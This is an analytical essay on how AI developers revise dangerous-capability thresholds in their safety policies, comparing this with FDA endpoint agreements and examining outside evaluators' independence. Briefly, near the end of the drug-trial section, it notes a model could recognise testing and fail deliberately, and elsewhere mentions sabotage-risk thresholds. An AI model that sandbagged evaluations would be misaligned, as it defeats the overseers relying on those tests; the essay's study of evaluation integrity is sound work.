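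When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it acknowledged four ways it had fallen short of the first version (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and failed to design the tests in one area to show the required safety margin.

The new version doubled the interval between rounds of testing, dropped the fixed margin and stopped naming the tests. Anthropic said that testing every three months had made its teams favour frequent tests over good ones, and that the science couldn't yet support a precise margin. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic didn't have to publish the list. But a company that simply found the rules inconvenient would have made the same changes.

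The timing of the February 2026 change is harder to defend. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the old threshold as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, in a new version of the policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. The new threshold is probably much harder to cross, because a company could automate a great deal of junior research without doubling the pace of the whole field.

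Anthropic did keep some of what the old threshold would have required. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining the risks of a model with bad goals and how it had dealt with them. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for all frontier models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day it described the difficulty. The new policy also has a separate threshold for models with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, which a model could cross long before it doubled the pace of progress.

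The same rewrite removed a more important promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now says it can't promise this alone, because a careful company that stopped might leave the lead to careless ones. This argument about competition is serious, but it is unrelated to whether the old thresholds were in the right place.

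The definition of doubling has since become more exact. In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth (nine squared) rather than 18-fold. In July, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not apply if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. If progress would have halved without AI, and AI restored it to its usual pace, the threshold would not count as met even though AI would account for half of the progress.

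However, the July text allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it expects, before observing one. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of future models and its overall rate of progress. Under the policy, this declaration means that at least one external reviewer must examine any risk report on such models that Anthropic redacts heavily. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day before the declaration, the company had said, though without certainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic could therefore have delayed the review requirement by waiting to declare the threshold met.

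It is hard to say whether the May 2026 change to the threshold for novel weapons made it stricter or looser overall. Before, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Now it must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is harder than helping. But the threshold is also easier to meet in two ways, because the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19 and the team can have millions of dollars. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic described this as a clarification and not a substantive revision. That description understates the change, since it altered what a model has to be able to do to cross the threshold.

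### A precaution and a loosening at the same release

The release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 shows why it is hard to give Anthropic a single verdict. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices on making biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold, but it turned on the stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. A cautious regulator would also want those safeguards to apply until the developer could show that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution on biology with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

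Eight days before the release, though, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that those safeguards had to meet. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that the safeguards included stronger defences against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to guard against. It argued that the biological threat came from many people getting round the model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. This reasoning is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing six months earlier, when no model was about to trigger the standard.

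### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI

Google DeepMind made its thresholds vaguer between the second and third versions of its framework, both from 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared the two texts. The second version set the threshold for AI research at substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x" the rates of 2020–2024, while the third refers to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The third version also replaced two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with one that has none. It also lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose.

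Google DeepMind did not publish a changelog explaining these edits. It also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and became the only one of the twelve developers to cover all four of the main risk areas that Stelling and colleagues looked for. The framework therefore now covers more risks, but there is less in it that an outsider can check.

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released its o3 model the next day. The new version no longer tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies. Stelling and colleagues note that the new version also lacks the earlier one's dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk. It does give explicit criteria for which risks OpenAI tracks, such as whether the harm is severe and measurable. A day is too short for outsiders to judge new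 rules before the company applies them, though OpenAI must have been working on the revision for much longer.

The most suspicious case is xAI's. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. The final framework also replaced a commitment to outside testing of safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" share material with outsiders. The draft wasn't a promise, and Stelling and colleagues don't claim to know why xAI changed it. But with the thresholds removed, nobody can use xAI's framework to say that Grok 4 crossed them.

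### What ratings of the frameworks can show

Stelling and colleagues based their low scores for developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, divided among four areas of equal weight: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. Phrases like "we may consider" received lower scores than "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. The team published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

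| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis, including thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% |

Thresholds fall in the area where AI companies are weakest. A hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 39% in that area, compared with 75% on governance. Companies can borrow the use of risk committees and auditors from banking, but no older industry has a method they can copy for measuring how dangerous an AI model is.

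The scores are only a rough guide. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also counted what companies do outside their frameworks. SaferAI, which produced the larger study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

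Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. They acknowledge that a developer could earn a high score for a clear threshold that is set far too high to catch a dangerous model. The ratings are useful for detecting vague commitments and can reveal ones that have been removed, but they can't show whether a precise threshold favours the company that wrote it.

### Correction or convenience

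Developers reply that the first thresholds were guesses. Anthropic says it chose its early threshold for self-copying in an attempt to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". It also says that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or give warnings too soon. In 2023 nobody had run a programme like this before, so the first rules probably contained mistakes. A regulator that forced companies to keep a bad threshold would waste effort on harmless models and might miss dangerous ones.

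Developers can also gain from an alarming result. Leicht argues that evidence of dangerous ability draws media attention and supports a company's claim to be building something powerful. This weakens the suspicion that developers always want low scores. But a high score can bring publicity without crossing the threshold that would place burdens on the company. A company that wanted the publicity without the burdens would prefer an impressive score and a threshold slightly above it. If Leicht is right, people should worry somewhat less about weak elicitation and more about where developers set their thresholds.

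The direction in which a developer revises its thresholds is some evidence about its motive. If the early thresholds were honest guesses, some would have been too low and others too high, so the corrections should go both ways. Anthropic's do, more or less, although its new thresholds mostly concern abilities that models did not yet have, while the two it loosened most clearly concerned abilities that models were approaching. This pattern fits a company that relaxes rules when they begin to constrain it, but it also fits one that thinks hardest about a rule when it is about to matter, so direction can't settle the question alone.

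A developer that changes a threshold before it tests a model can't be reacting to that model's score, but outsiders can't tell from the publication date when staff saw the results. Companies could record when they first proposed each change and what they knew about unreleased models at the time. They could also delay any loosening until after the next release, unless an outside body agreed that the old threshold was wrong. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust whose members hold no shares in the company. That is better than leaving the decision to executives, but it still keeps it inside the company's own institutions.

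Outsiders should also be able to check the reason for a change. A specialist could dispute Anthropic's claim that self-copying at its original level didn't need stronger safeguards, because it is a claim about a threat. A statement that the new wording better reflects the company's intentions is much harder to dispute, because only the company knows what it intended.

The most useful evidence would come from a developer judging its current models by both the old and new versions of a threshold whenever it changes one, and publishing both results. This would take little work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, already has a section on how its thresholds have changed since the previous report. It could add whether Anthropic's current models would cross the entry-level researcher threshold that the company dropped in February. If they would, the public lost little from the change,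 provided Anthropic already had the safeguards that crossing the threshold once required. If it lacked any of them, outsiders would know which protections they had lost, whatever the company's motive.

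## What drug trials show about sponsors helping to choose the endpoint

Drug companies have helped to design the tests of their own products for decades, under a regulator that can keep a product off the market. The company developing a drug, known as the sponsor, normally pays for the trials and proposes the endpoint, which is the outcome that decides whether a trial succeeded. Some endpoints are things patients care about, such as heart attacks. Others are stand-ins that researchers can measure sooner, such as the level of a fat in the blood. The score in the invented biology evaluation is also a stand-in, since it measures how well a model answers 200 questions about failed experiments, while the outcome people fear is an outbreak.

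### How a company and the FDA settle an endpoint

In the US, the drug company drafts the protocol, the detailed plan of a trial, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comments on it at set meetings, including one before the large final trials begin. Since 1997, companies have also been able to ask for a Special Protocol Assessment, through which the FDA can give its agreement in writing before the trial starts.

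The FDA's guide to the procedure is *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018). A trial must not have begun, and the company must normally have discussed it with the agency beforehand. The company submits a single protocol with specific questions and explains its choice of endpoint, dose, comparison group and statistical analysis. The FDA aims to answer within 45 days, a target it adopted in connection with the fees that drug companies pay it. If it needs outside advice, it tells the company by day 45, then aims to reply within 45 days of getting the advice. If the company sends a revised protocol during the review, a new 45-day period starts.

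If the FDA disagrees with the plan, the company may run the trial anyway, but it risks rejection when it applies for approval. If the FDA agrees, its agreement covers only the critical parts of the design. It doesn't guarantee approval, because the agency later judges the whole application.

Once testing starts, the agreement can change only if both sides consent in writing, or if the head of the reviewing division decides that "a substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug has emerged since. The guide's examples are data that cast doubt on the endpoint, new safety concerns, a shift in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease, and false or missing facts in the company's request. The FDA must give its reasons in writing and offer a meeting, and the company can appeal. From 1997 to 2016, the agency's drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements and withdrew less than 1% of them.

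AI developers, by contrast, can revise their own capability thresholds without anyone's written consent. The drug procedure is not very open, though. When the FDA consults outside advisers about a protocol, the public generally can't attend, so patients and rival researchers learn about the choice of endpoint after the FDA and the sponsor have made it.

### The endpoint that Amarin lost

Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug that lowers triglycerides, a kind of fat in the blood. In July 2012 the FDA approved it for people with levels above 500 mg/dL, mainly because levels that high can inflame the pancreas. About 1 in 50 American adults is in that group, according to BioWorld, while about 1 in 5 has a level above 200. Amarin also wanted to sell the drug to people with levels between 200 and 499 who were already taking statins, the standard cholesterol drugs.

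On 6 July 2009 Amarin and the FDA signed a Special Protocol Assessment for a trial of such patients, called ANCHOR. The main endpoint was the percentage change in triglycerides over 12 weeks, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2015) recounted in a later lawsuit between them. Lowering triglycerides would do little for these patients unless it also meant fewer heart attacks and strokes. In 2009 the FDA was willing to infer that it did, and had approved other drugs on a similar basis.

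As a precaution, the agency would not accept Amarin's application until the company had enrolled at least half the patients for a second trial, REDUCE-IT, which would count heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Amarin later said that this condition cost it more than $100 million and delayed its application by more than 16 months. The two sides signed a separate agreement on the design of REDUCE-IT in August 2011, when Amarin expected the trial to need about 8,000 patients and six years.

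ANCHOR met all its targets. Triglycerides fell by 21.5% relative to placebo, and Amarin applied for approval in February 2013.

By then, trials had cast doubt on the reason for using triglycerides as an endpoint. *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015), by an FDA official, describes three that tested whether adding another drug to a statin would prevent cardiovascular events. ACCORD-Lipid used fenofibrate and reported in 2010. AIM-HIGH used niacin, and its organisers stopped it early, in 2011, because the drug wasn't working. HPS2-THRIVE, which also used niacin, had 25,673 patients and reported in March 2013. The drugs lowered triglycerides in all three trials, but none showed a significant reduction in cardiovascular events.

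On 16 October 2013 the FDA asked a panel of outside experts about Vascepa. They accepted that it lowered triglycerides but doubted that this would help patients, according to NEJM (2013), and voted 9–2 to wait for the results of REDUCE-IT. Thirteen days later the FDA withdrew the ANCHOR agreement, saying that a change in triglycerides was no longer enough to "establish the effectiveness" of a drug meant to reduce cardiovascular risk in these patients, according to BioCentury's *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update*. Amarin appealed through three levels of the agency and lost. In April 2015 the FDA refused the application, though it acknowledged that the trial had followed the plan and met its endpoint.

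Amarin had some reason to feel cheated. The court understood these agreements to mean that the FDA must approve a drug that meets the agreed benchmarks, which is considerably more than the agency now promises in its guide. The FDA and Amarin had also amended the ANCHOR agreement two months after the ACCORD-Lipid results came out in March 2010, and they kept triglycerides as the endpoint. Rosebraugh explains that the agency was waiting for the larger niacin trials before changing its position on the older drugs. It eventually treated those drugs the same way, removing their use alongside statins from the labels of Niaspan, a niacin drug, and Trilipix, a fenofibrate drug.

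If a regulator had agreed to accept the 200 biology questions, and studies of other models then showed that scores on written tests poorly predict how much a novice achieves in a laboratory, a withdrawal rule like the FDA's would let the regulator drop the test. But it would have to cite the new evidence and hear the developer's reply. The rule would also bind the developer, which could not replace a threshold just because its next model was about to cross it.

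### The trial that counted heart attacks

REDUCE-IT enrolled more than 8,000 patients, over 70% of whom had already had a cardiovascular event, according to *Cardiovascular Diseases and Marine Oils*. After a median of 4.9 years, 17.2% of patients on Vascepa had died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack, a stroke or one of two related events, compared with 22.0% on placebo. *Global eligibility and cost effectiveness of icosapent ethyl* gives the hazard ratio as 0.75, a 25% reduction in risk. The absolute difference was 4.8 percentage points, or about one patient spared such an event for every 21 treated. In November 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 16–0 to recommend the wider use (Brennan 2019, *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Unanimously in Favor of Expanding Amarin's Vascepa Label*), and the FDA approved it.

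If that result is right, the FDA's caution delayed a useful approval by about six years. The harm was limited because doctors can prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses. Amarin said that more than half of Vascepa prescriptions in the year to March 2014 were already for patients like those in ANCHOR. The result also doesn't show that triglycerides are a good endpoint. Vascepa may protect the heart in some other way, and a stand-in that predicts benefit for one drug but not for three others is a poor guide to whether the next drug will work.

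Even this trial led to a dispute over its placebo. Amarin gave the comparison group mineral oil, and some of their test results got worse. A marker of inflammation, hs-CRP, rose by a third, from 2.1 to 2.8 mg/L. LDL cholesterol rose by 10.5%, according to *Update of the risk assessment of mineral oil hydrocarbons in food*. If the oil harmed people, perhaps by interfering with their statins, some of Vascepa's apparent benefit came from the placebo's harm. Critics point to STRENGTH, a trial of a different omega-3 product that used corn oil as its placebo and found no benefit.

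Defenders reply in *Do patients benefit from omega-3 fatty acids?* that the changes were very small in absolute terms and were not associated with the reduction in events. *Unraveling the discrepancies between REDUCE-IT and STRENGTH trials with omega-3 fatty acids* reports that the FDA concluded mineral oil was unlikely to account for the whole benefit. That seems fair, but it leaves the size of the benefit uncertain. The two sides had agreed on the design in advance, the endpoint was one that patients care about, and the trial ran for years, but the choice of placebo still affects how people interpret the result.

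Nobody can run a trial like REDUCE-IT for biological weapons, because the outcome that matters is an outbreak. The closest substitute, a human uplift study using harmless laboratory work, is another stand-in. Drug researchers often settle for stand-ins even when they could measure the real outcome. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that 189 of 192 published trials comparing statins with each other or with other drugs reported only stand-ins such as cholesterol.

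### Outcomes that change after the results

A company that has agreed on an endpoint can still emphasise a different one when it publishes. In *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004), Chan and colleagues compared the plans and published results of 102 trials that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the kind meant to decide the result. The odds of being reported in full were also higher for statistically significant findings than for others, 2.4 times as high for benefits and 4.7 times as high for harms. When asked whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 42 of the 49 researchers who answered said no, despite clear evidence that they had.

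Public registers were supposed to fix this by recording the planned outcomes in advance. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked how well this worked by reading every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals had endorsed reporting rules that let researchers change an outcome if they disclose the change. Of 67 trials, 58 broke the rules badly enough to need a correction. On average, each trial added more than five outcomes without declaring them as new.

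The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes, with 96% correctly reported, but rejected all 20 letters it received. It told the team that it uses its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

Writing the test down in advance therefore does little unless somebody compares the plan with the result and can enforce a correction. Goldacre and colleagues needed only one to seven hours per trial to make this comparison, though just 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available full protocol from before the trial began. An AI developer could file the tasks, number of attempts, token budget and scoring rule for each dangerous capability evaluation with an outside body before running it, while keeping the questions secret.

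Neither study was limited to company-funded trials, and academics switch outcomes too. A researcher with no product to sell may still want an interesting paper. An outside evaluator of AI models could be similarly tempted by a striking result that would attract attention, so it should file its plans as well.

### Why sponsored trials tend to favour the sponsor

The broadest evidence on the effect of company money is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that each compared sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies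 found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to groups, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers inferred a bias that the standard checklists for trial quality don't catch. An auditor who checked AI evaluations against a similar checklist could miss the same kind of bias.

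A more innocent explanation for part of the gap is that companies may drop weak drugs early and pay for trials mainly of the ones they expect to succeed. Trials that compare two companies' drugs directly are a better test of this idea, because two drugs can't each be better than the other.

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) examined 30 abstracts of sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs. They replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and had two doctors judge which drug came out ahead. The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same pair of drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid for them.

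The team then looked for design choices that could have produced this pattern. The best dose of risperidone was about 4–8 mg a day, and higher doses caused more side effects without working better. Its manufacturer's trials used 2–6 mg, while competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Others raised the competing drug's dose slowly in a short study, leaving it less time to work, or didn't exclude patients it had already failed to help.

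Giving a competitor's drug at the wrong dose is much like testing a model with a weak harness. The trial's numbers are accurate, but they don't measure how well the drug works at the right dose.

Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative and say they have no proof that these choices changed the results. Companies might also have published favorable trials and withheld unfavorable ones, which would produce the same pattern even if no doses were rigged. Either explanation would be a reason for concern about AI evaluations, because developers choose both how to test and what to publish.

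The pattern persists in recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of the trials funded only by companies favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those funded by companies and others together. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, since people tend to cite successes. The gap between them is more informative, and it gives a modest reason to think that a second funder helps.

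### A regulator that worked too closely with the company

The FDA gave up an endpoint it had accepted in advance in Amarin's case, but it relied on a proxy for clinical benefit when it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. On 7 June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval based on the drug's effect on amyloid plaques in patients' brains, although its advisory committee had not recommended approval. Several committee members resigned in protest, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022).

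*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the staff report from an 18-month investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, describes the FDA's review of Biogen's drug Aduhelm as "atypical." Between July 2019 and July 2020, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges about the drug. At least 40 of these were meetings of a joint working group, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The FDA didn't properly document at least 66 of the calls and emails (Advisory Board, 2023), and nobody knows the true total because the agency kept no clear record (BioPharma Dive).

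The FDA and the company also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA had done this only nine times before, typically for cancer drugs. The investigators thought it was inappropriate because the FDA was divided. Its statisticians had argued that there was too little evidence that the drug helped patients. A committee that reads one document from both parties may not learn how strongly some of the regulator's staff disagree.

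With aducanumab, the company and the agency worked together to interpret results they already had. The Special Protocol Assessment also depends on contact between company and agency, so contact in itself was not the problem. In that process, though, the company asks specific questions before the trial, and the agency must answer in writing. An AI developer could reasonably explain its model to a government tester at length before the test. If the tester then drafts its conclusions jointly with the developer, it gives up much of the value of being separate, and an incomplete record makes it hard for anyone to find out later what happened.

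### Carelessness that hurts one company and helps another

The comparison with drugs has a serious flaw, because a careless drug trial usually hurts the company that runs it. In REDUCE-IT, the gap between the groups was 4.8 percentage points. If half the patients on Vascepa had never swallowed their capsules, the gap would have shrunk to about 2.4 points, and Amarin would have needed about four times as many patients, or more than 32,000, to have the same chance of detecting it. A company in this position has a strong commercial reason to make sure patients take the drug and doctors measure the results properly.

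Random errors in a drug trial mostly make an effective drug look ineffective, which hurts the sponsor. Some kinds of carelessness do help the sponsor, such as letting doctors learn who is on placebo. An AI developer trying to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability wants to find nothing, so random errors work in its favour.

In some drug trials, the sponsor has the same incentive as an AI developer. A non-inferiority trial is designed to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Before the trial, researchers set a margin, which is the largest shortfall they would tolerate. The new drug passes if the results rule out a larger shortfall.

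| Study | Result the company wants | What random errors tend to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial against placebo | The drug works better | A real benefit, so the company loses |
| Non-inferiority trial | The new drug is about as good as the old one | A real shortfall, so the company gains |
| Dangerous capability evaluation | The model scores below the threshold | A real ability, so the company gains |

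Suppose an existing drug cures 60% of patients and a placebo cures 40%, and a new drug passes if the trial shows it is less than 10 points worse than the existing one. A new drug that does nothing cures 40% in a well-run trial, which is 20 points worse, so it fails. But if only a quarter of the patients in each group take their pills, the existing drug cures about 45% and the new one still cures 40%. The difference is then only 5 points, so the new drug passes if the trial has enough patients.

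### Showing that the test could have found something

A trial has assay sensitivity if it can tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. It is hard to tell from the result of a non-inferiority trial whether the trial had it, because two drugs also look alike if the trial couldn't have detected a difference. The most direct safeguard is to add a placebo group. In the example, the existing drug would beat placebo by only 5 points instead of the expected 20, and readers would see that something had gone wrong. When a placebo group would be unethical, researchers have to point to earlier trials in which the existing drug reliably beat placebo, and show that they ran the new trial in much the same way.

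A dangerous capability evaluation needs the same kind of check, such as the planted-ability tests described earlier. A check that takes less work is to run the whole evaluation on an older model whose best score other teams have already established. If the biology team's setup gets 40% from a model that others have brought to 55%, the team's low score for the new model is very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

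Passing that check is necessary but not sufficient. A harness that suits last year's model may not suit this year's, just as a trial design that worked for one group of patients may not work for another. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and fail deliberately, a problem that drug researchers don't have.

The FDA expects a company running a non-inferiority trial to derive its margin from the existing drug's estimated effect and to justify it. Heres and colleagues criticised trials in which a new drug would have counted as equivalent to another even if it had little more than 60% of the other's effect. The equivalent margin for an AI model should depend on how much scores on similar tests have risen with stronger elicitation.

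In the biology evaluation, a better setup raised the score from 35% to 60%, an elicitation gap of 25 points. Suppose evaluators had seen gaps of that size before but had only a quick setup available. To rule out a true ability of 50%, they would need a score clearly below 25%. On 200 questions, that means about 19% or less, allowing for luck in the choice of questions. A score of 35% would be far too high, even though it is 15 points below the 50% threshold.

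Anthropic dropped the fixed safety margin from its policy in 2024 because it thought the science wasn't good enough to set one precisely. Drug researchers also have to estimate their margins from imperfect historical data, but the FDA still asks them to state a number and justify it. A rough margin that outsiders can dispute would be better than none.

### What the FDA has that AI testers lack

The FDA can keep a drug off the market by refusing to approve it. No American agency has that power over AI models. A drug company puts up with arguments about its endpoint, margin and dose because the agency will judge its application. An AI developer that disliked a government tester's proposed threshold could decline it.

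The FDA also sees the full data behind an application, down to individual patients. Its statisticians can rerun the analysis and compare the results with the protocol, whatever the company chooses to highlight. The frequent switching that Chan and colleagues and the COMPare team found was in journal articles, whose readers mostly can't make these checks. A developer's published report on its own tests is closer to a journal article than to a drug application, because the developer chooses what goes into it.

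Review time is a smaller obstacle than it might appear, because a developer can use the same biology evaluation on several models in a row, whereas a drug protocol is for one trial. A regulator could agree on the threshold, scoring rule and minimum elicitation once, and reopen the agreement when new evidence came in. If each model needed its own agreement, a 45-day review would take up most of the two months or so between a leading developer's releases.

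Several parts of the drug system could work for AI even before anyone has the power to block a release. A developer and an outside body could agree on the test in writing before the results exist, allow changes only for stated scientific reasons, log their contacts, and require proof that the test could detect the ability. The condition that the FDA attached to ANCHOR would be harder to copy. Amarin spent more than $100 million to meet it because the company could not apply for approval otherwise. In the AI version, a regulator could refuse to consider a score on written questions until the developer had enrolled half the volunteers for a human uplift study, which would stop the cheap test from permanently replacing the expensive one.

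## How independent outside evaluators and red teams are

Outside evaluators don't lose sales when a model fails a dangerous capability evaluation, and neither do outside red teams, which attack a model to find ways of making it misbehave. But both need the developer to give them access to the model, and the developer may also pay them, decide what they examine and read their report before the public does. Any of these arrangements can make outsiders reluctant to report bad results, and some can prevent even a determined outsider from finding them.

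Evaluators have tried to write their own rules for independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter about embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations. The Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, also publishes AEF-1, a standard listing minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations of any kind.

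### Payment

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or in credits for using its models, though some decline. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that no payment depends on the results. The Forum's signatories want every developer to follow that rule. It stops developers from paying more for favorable results, but an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer still has a reason to keep that developer happy.

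Evaluators differ in what they accept from AI developers. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses which in each public report. The auditing institute AVERI took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). METR says on its website that several developers have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research as well as evaluations.

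An evaluator that refuses a developer's money has to find funding elsewhere, usually from philanthropists. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objects that many of the Forum's members grew with funding from effective altruism, a charitable movement with close ties to the AI industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. Evaluators could easily fix the disclosure problem. The effect of the donors' influence is less clear. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer a reassuring result, but many of these donors give because they fear AI, and they might find an alarming result more persuasive.

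### The next invitation

An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has an incentive to report favourable results, even if its fee is the same whatever it finds. Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of being invited back after each evaluation, so it can expect nine more on average (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If an honest but unwelcome report cuts the chance of the next invitation to 60%, and the chance returns to 90% after that, the expected number falls to six (0.6 × 10).

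An evaluator that refuses payment from developers still depends on them for access to new models, without which it has little to offer its donors. The Forum's signatories want protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but they don't ask for a guarantee that they will be invited back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 doesn't address developers' ability to use future access as leverage, and this criticism is hard to dispute while access remains voluntary.

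*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes rotating assessors away from a developer after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. An assessor that knows it must leave has less to gain from pleasing the developer. But there are only a few leading developers, so an assessor that has to leave one will soon want work from another, which may have read its last report and may be reluctant to hire a harsh assessor.

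An evaluator that works for several developers depends less on each of them. But those developers may give it less access because they worry that what it learns will reach their competitors.

### Access and information

Charnock and colleagues, in their January 2026 review of access for dangerous capability evaluations, sort current and possible arrangements into three levels:

- **Black-box access with minimal information.** Evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
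- **Grey-box access with substantial information.** Evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. This might suit a model with a significant jump in ability.
- **White-box access with comprehensive information.** Evaluators can examine all the internals and retrain the model. This might suit a step change in ability, or a case where the release decision depends on the result.

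Dangerous capability evaluations are supposed to affect the release decision, so the review's reasoning supports white-box access for most of them. Outside evaluators often have only black-box access. Developers worry about theft and leaks, but Charnock and colleagues think developers could control most of that risk with confidentiality agreements, on-site rooms, and interfaces that let evaluators run deep tests without copying the model.

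Outside evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on its own tests and the model's reasoning, and partly on OpenAI's assertions about things like training and elicitation. METR disclosed this, so readers could give its conclusion less weight. But if the developer was wrong about how well it had drawn out the model's capabilities, the outside assessment could repeat the mistake under an independent organisation's name.

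In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced its first four embedded assessors in November, but critics told reporters that it had given them much less access than promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

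Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees with the critics about the facts. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to selected alignment tests and a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and says that this isn't comparable to an employee's access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is a useful safeguard because a refusal then has consequences for the developer. The Forum's signatories want assessors to have more access than this, equal to that of a developer's own senior risk assessors except for customers' data.

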